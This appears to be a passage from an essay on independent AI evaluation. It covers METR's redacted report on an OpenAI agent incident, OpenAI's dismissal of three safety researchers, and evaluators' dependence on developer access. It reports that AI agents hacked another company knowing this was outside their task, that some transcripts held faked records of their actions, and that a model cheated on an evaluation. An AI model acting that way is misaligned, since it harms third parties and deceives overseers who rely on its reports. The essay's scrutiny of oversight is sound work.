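The researchers had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information, and the two sides tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. The researchers' private report to OpenAI included over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty extracts in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, including how much computing the agents could use, and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model.

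METR opened the report with a redaction summary statement like the one in the Frontier Risk Report. Even so, a reader who wants to know whether an agent understood that it was doing something wrong would look at its exact words, and the paraphrased passages give her only the researchers' version.

OpenAI's comments covered more than confidential information, and in response the researchers made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation led to no changes in tone. Such edits can matter even if every fact stays in the report. For example, a summary could begin with the 700 agents that joined the attack or with the finding that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Readers have not seen the earlier drafts, so they can't tell how much the emphasis changed. The researchers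 did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, although OpenAI had drawn on their work.

The authors said in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They wanted to reduce the penalty for voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. They nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the seven questions, and said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set a strong precedent.

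Their defence is fairly convincing on the facts. The published report says that agents hacked another company while recognising that this was outside their task, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. No company would choose to publicise this. Even if the authors softened the report, it was still alarming. The Wall Street Journal credited it with preparing the ground for a national panic over AI safety, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was shaken by it and resigned days later.

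Concern about future invitations is harder to assess as a reason for editing, because it would apply to every investigation, and most strongly to the worst incidents, where the developer has the most to lose and the public most needs a blunt account. The authors disclosed this concern, but readers can't tell from the disclosure which sentences it changed. The authors could have given a government institute the last draft they wrote before receiving OpenAI's comments, and the institute could then have said whether the changes in emphasis were significant.

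### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Five or six weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on the incident.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said the company was extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and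 that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over his communication with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. In a post quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the only reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and reported her mistake within minutes. All three denied sharing confidential information outside the company.

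The three believed they were really dismissed for urging OpenAI and its competitors not to build models whose reasoning people could no longer read. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal reported that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on the app Signal. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for such conversations but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

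Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Mowshowitz acknowledged in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. But as Understanding AI pointed out, a company that had retaliated against critics would also have a strong incentive not to admit it, so remaining staff can't learn much from the denial. The researchers, too, have an obvious interest in having their own version believed.

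The dispute matters to evaluators whichever account is correct. If OpenAI is right, the dispute shows a developer taking its secrets as seriously as the argument for restraint assumes. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for their opinions or for contact with evaluators, although they had leaked nothing. In both cases, someone who had worked on METR's report was suspected despite METR's care over public comments.

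The dismissals may also reduce what evaluators learn. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but such fear would be a natural reaction. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz thought the quality of those rules would be an important early test. An evaluator's own rule on public comment can't replace them, because the employee risks losing her job.

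METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, which was consistent with its policy. It presumably knew a good deal about what Korbak had told it, but that knowledge was private, so the comment rule barred its staff from using it. However, the public heard nothing from one of the few organisations that might have helped it judge between the two accounts, and Korbak could not count on support from the people he had been assigned to help.

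### Dependence on access

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers can control the access evaluators depend on, which gives developers leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

If she is right, a developer can weaken criticism without threatening anybody or cutting a sentence. The Hugging Face report describes something very close to this when it mentions keeping future invitations in mind. METR takes no fees from developers, but it still needs access to their unreleased models. An evaluator that can also do useful work without access, for example by testing public models, risks less by annoying a developer.

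The record so far does not suggest that developers punish every criticism. On 8 May 2026, METR published its critical review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and in October Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. On 26 June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, and a month later OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI and METR signed a new agreement in November.

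This is encouraging, but it covers only the criticism METR chose to publish, and METR has said it left some out. OpenAI's November agreement was also narrower than METR had proposed. Outsiders can't tell whether that was a reaction to the August report or ordinary caution about secrets.

### Why growing access does not settle the question

METR's access has grown enormously since 2023. Its discretion probably helped earn this trust, since a serious leak would surely have made developers more reluctant. But several other things changed over the same period, so discretion may not explain all of the growth.

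Models became much more capable, so developers had more reason to want outside help. After the Hugging Face attack, developers found it harder to defend refusing evaluators in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* described OpenAI's September pledge of employee-like access as a response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House accord. In the invented example, each of these changes would make it harder for a developer to refuse a review, and access would grow even if evaluators became no more discreet.

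METR's comment rule also can't explain why Anthropic gave METR far more access than OpenAI did in autumn 2026, since the rule was the same at both. METR says it developed its confidentiality measures over time but gives no date for the comment rule, so access before and after the rule can't be clearly compared. It also gives no figures on whether developers share more because of the rule. Its list of published work shows the partnerships that went ahead, but not the requests that developers refused or their reasons.

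To study the effect, researchers would need data on those refusals. They could ask several evaluators for a confidential record of every request for access, their rules on public comment and what they had recently published about the developer. They could also describe invented evaluators to developers' legal and security staff and ask which ones they would admit. The descriptions would vary at random in the evaluators' record on leaks, comment rules and past criticism. Only a few dozen people make these decisions, and they might not answer frankly. Still, if they turned away discreet evaluators with a history of harsh reports, that would suggest developers wanted to avoid criticism as well as leaks.
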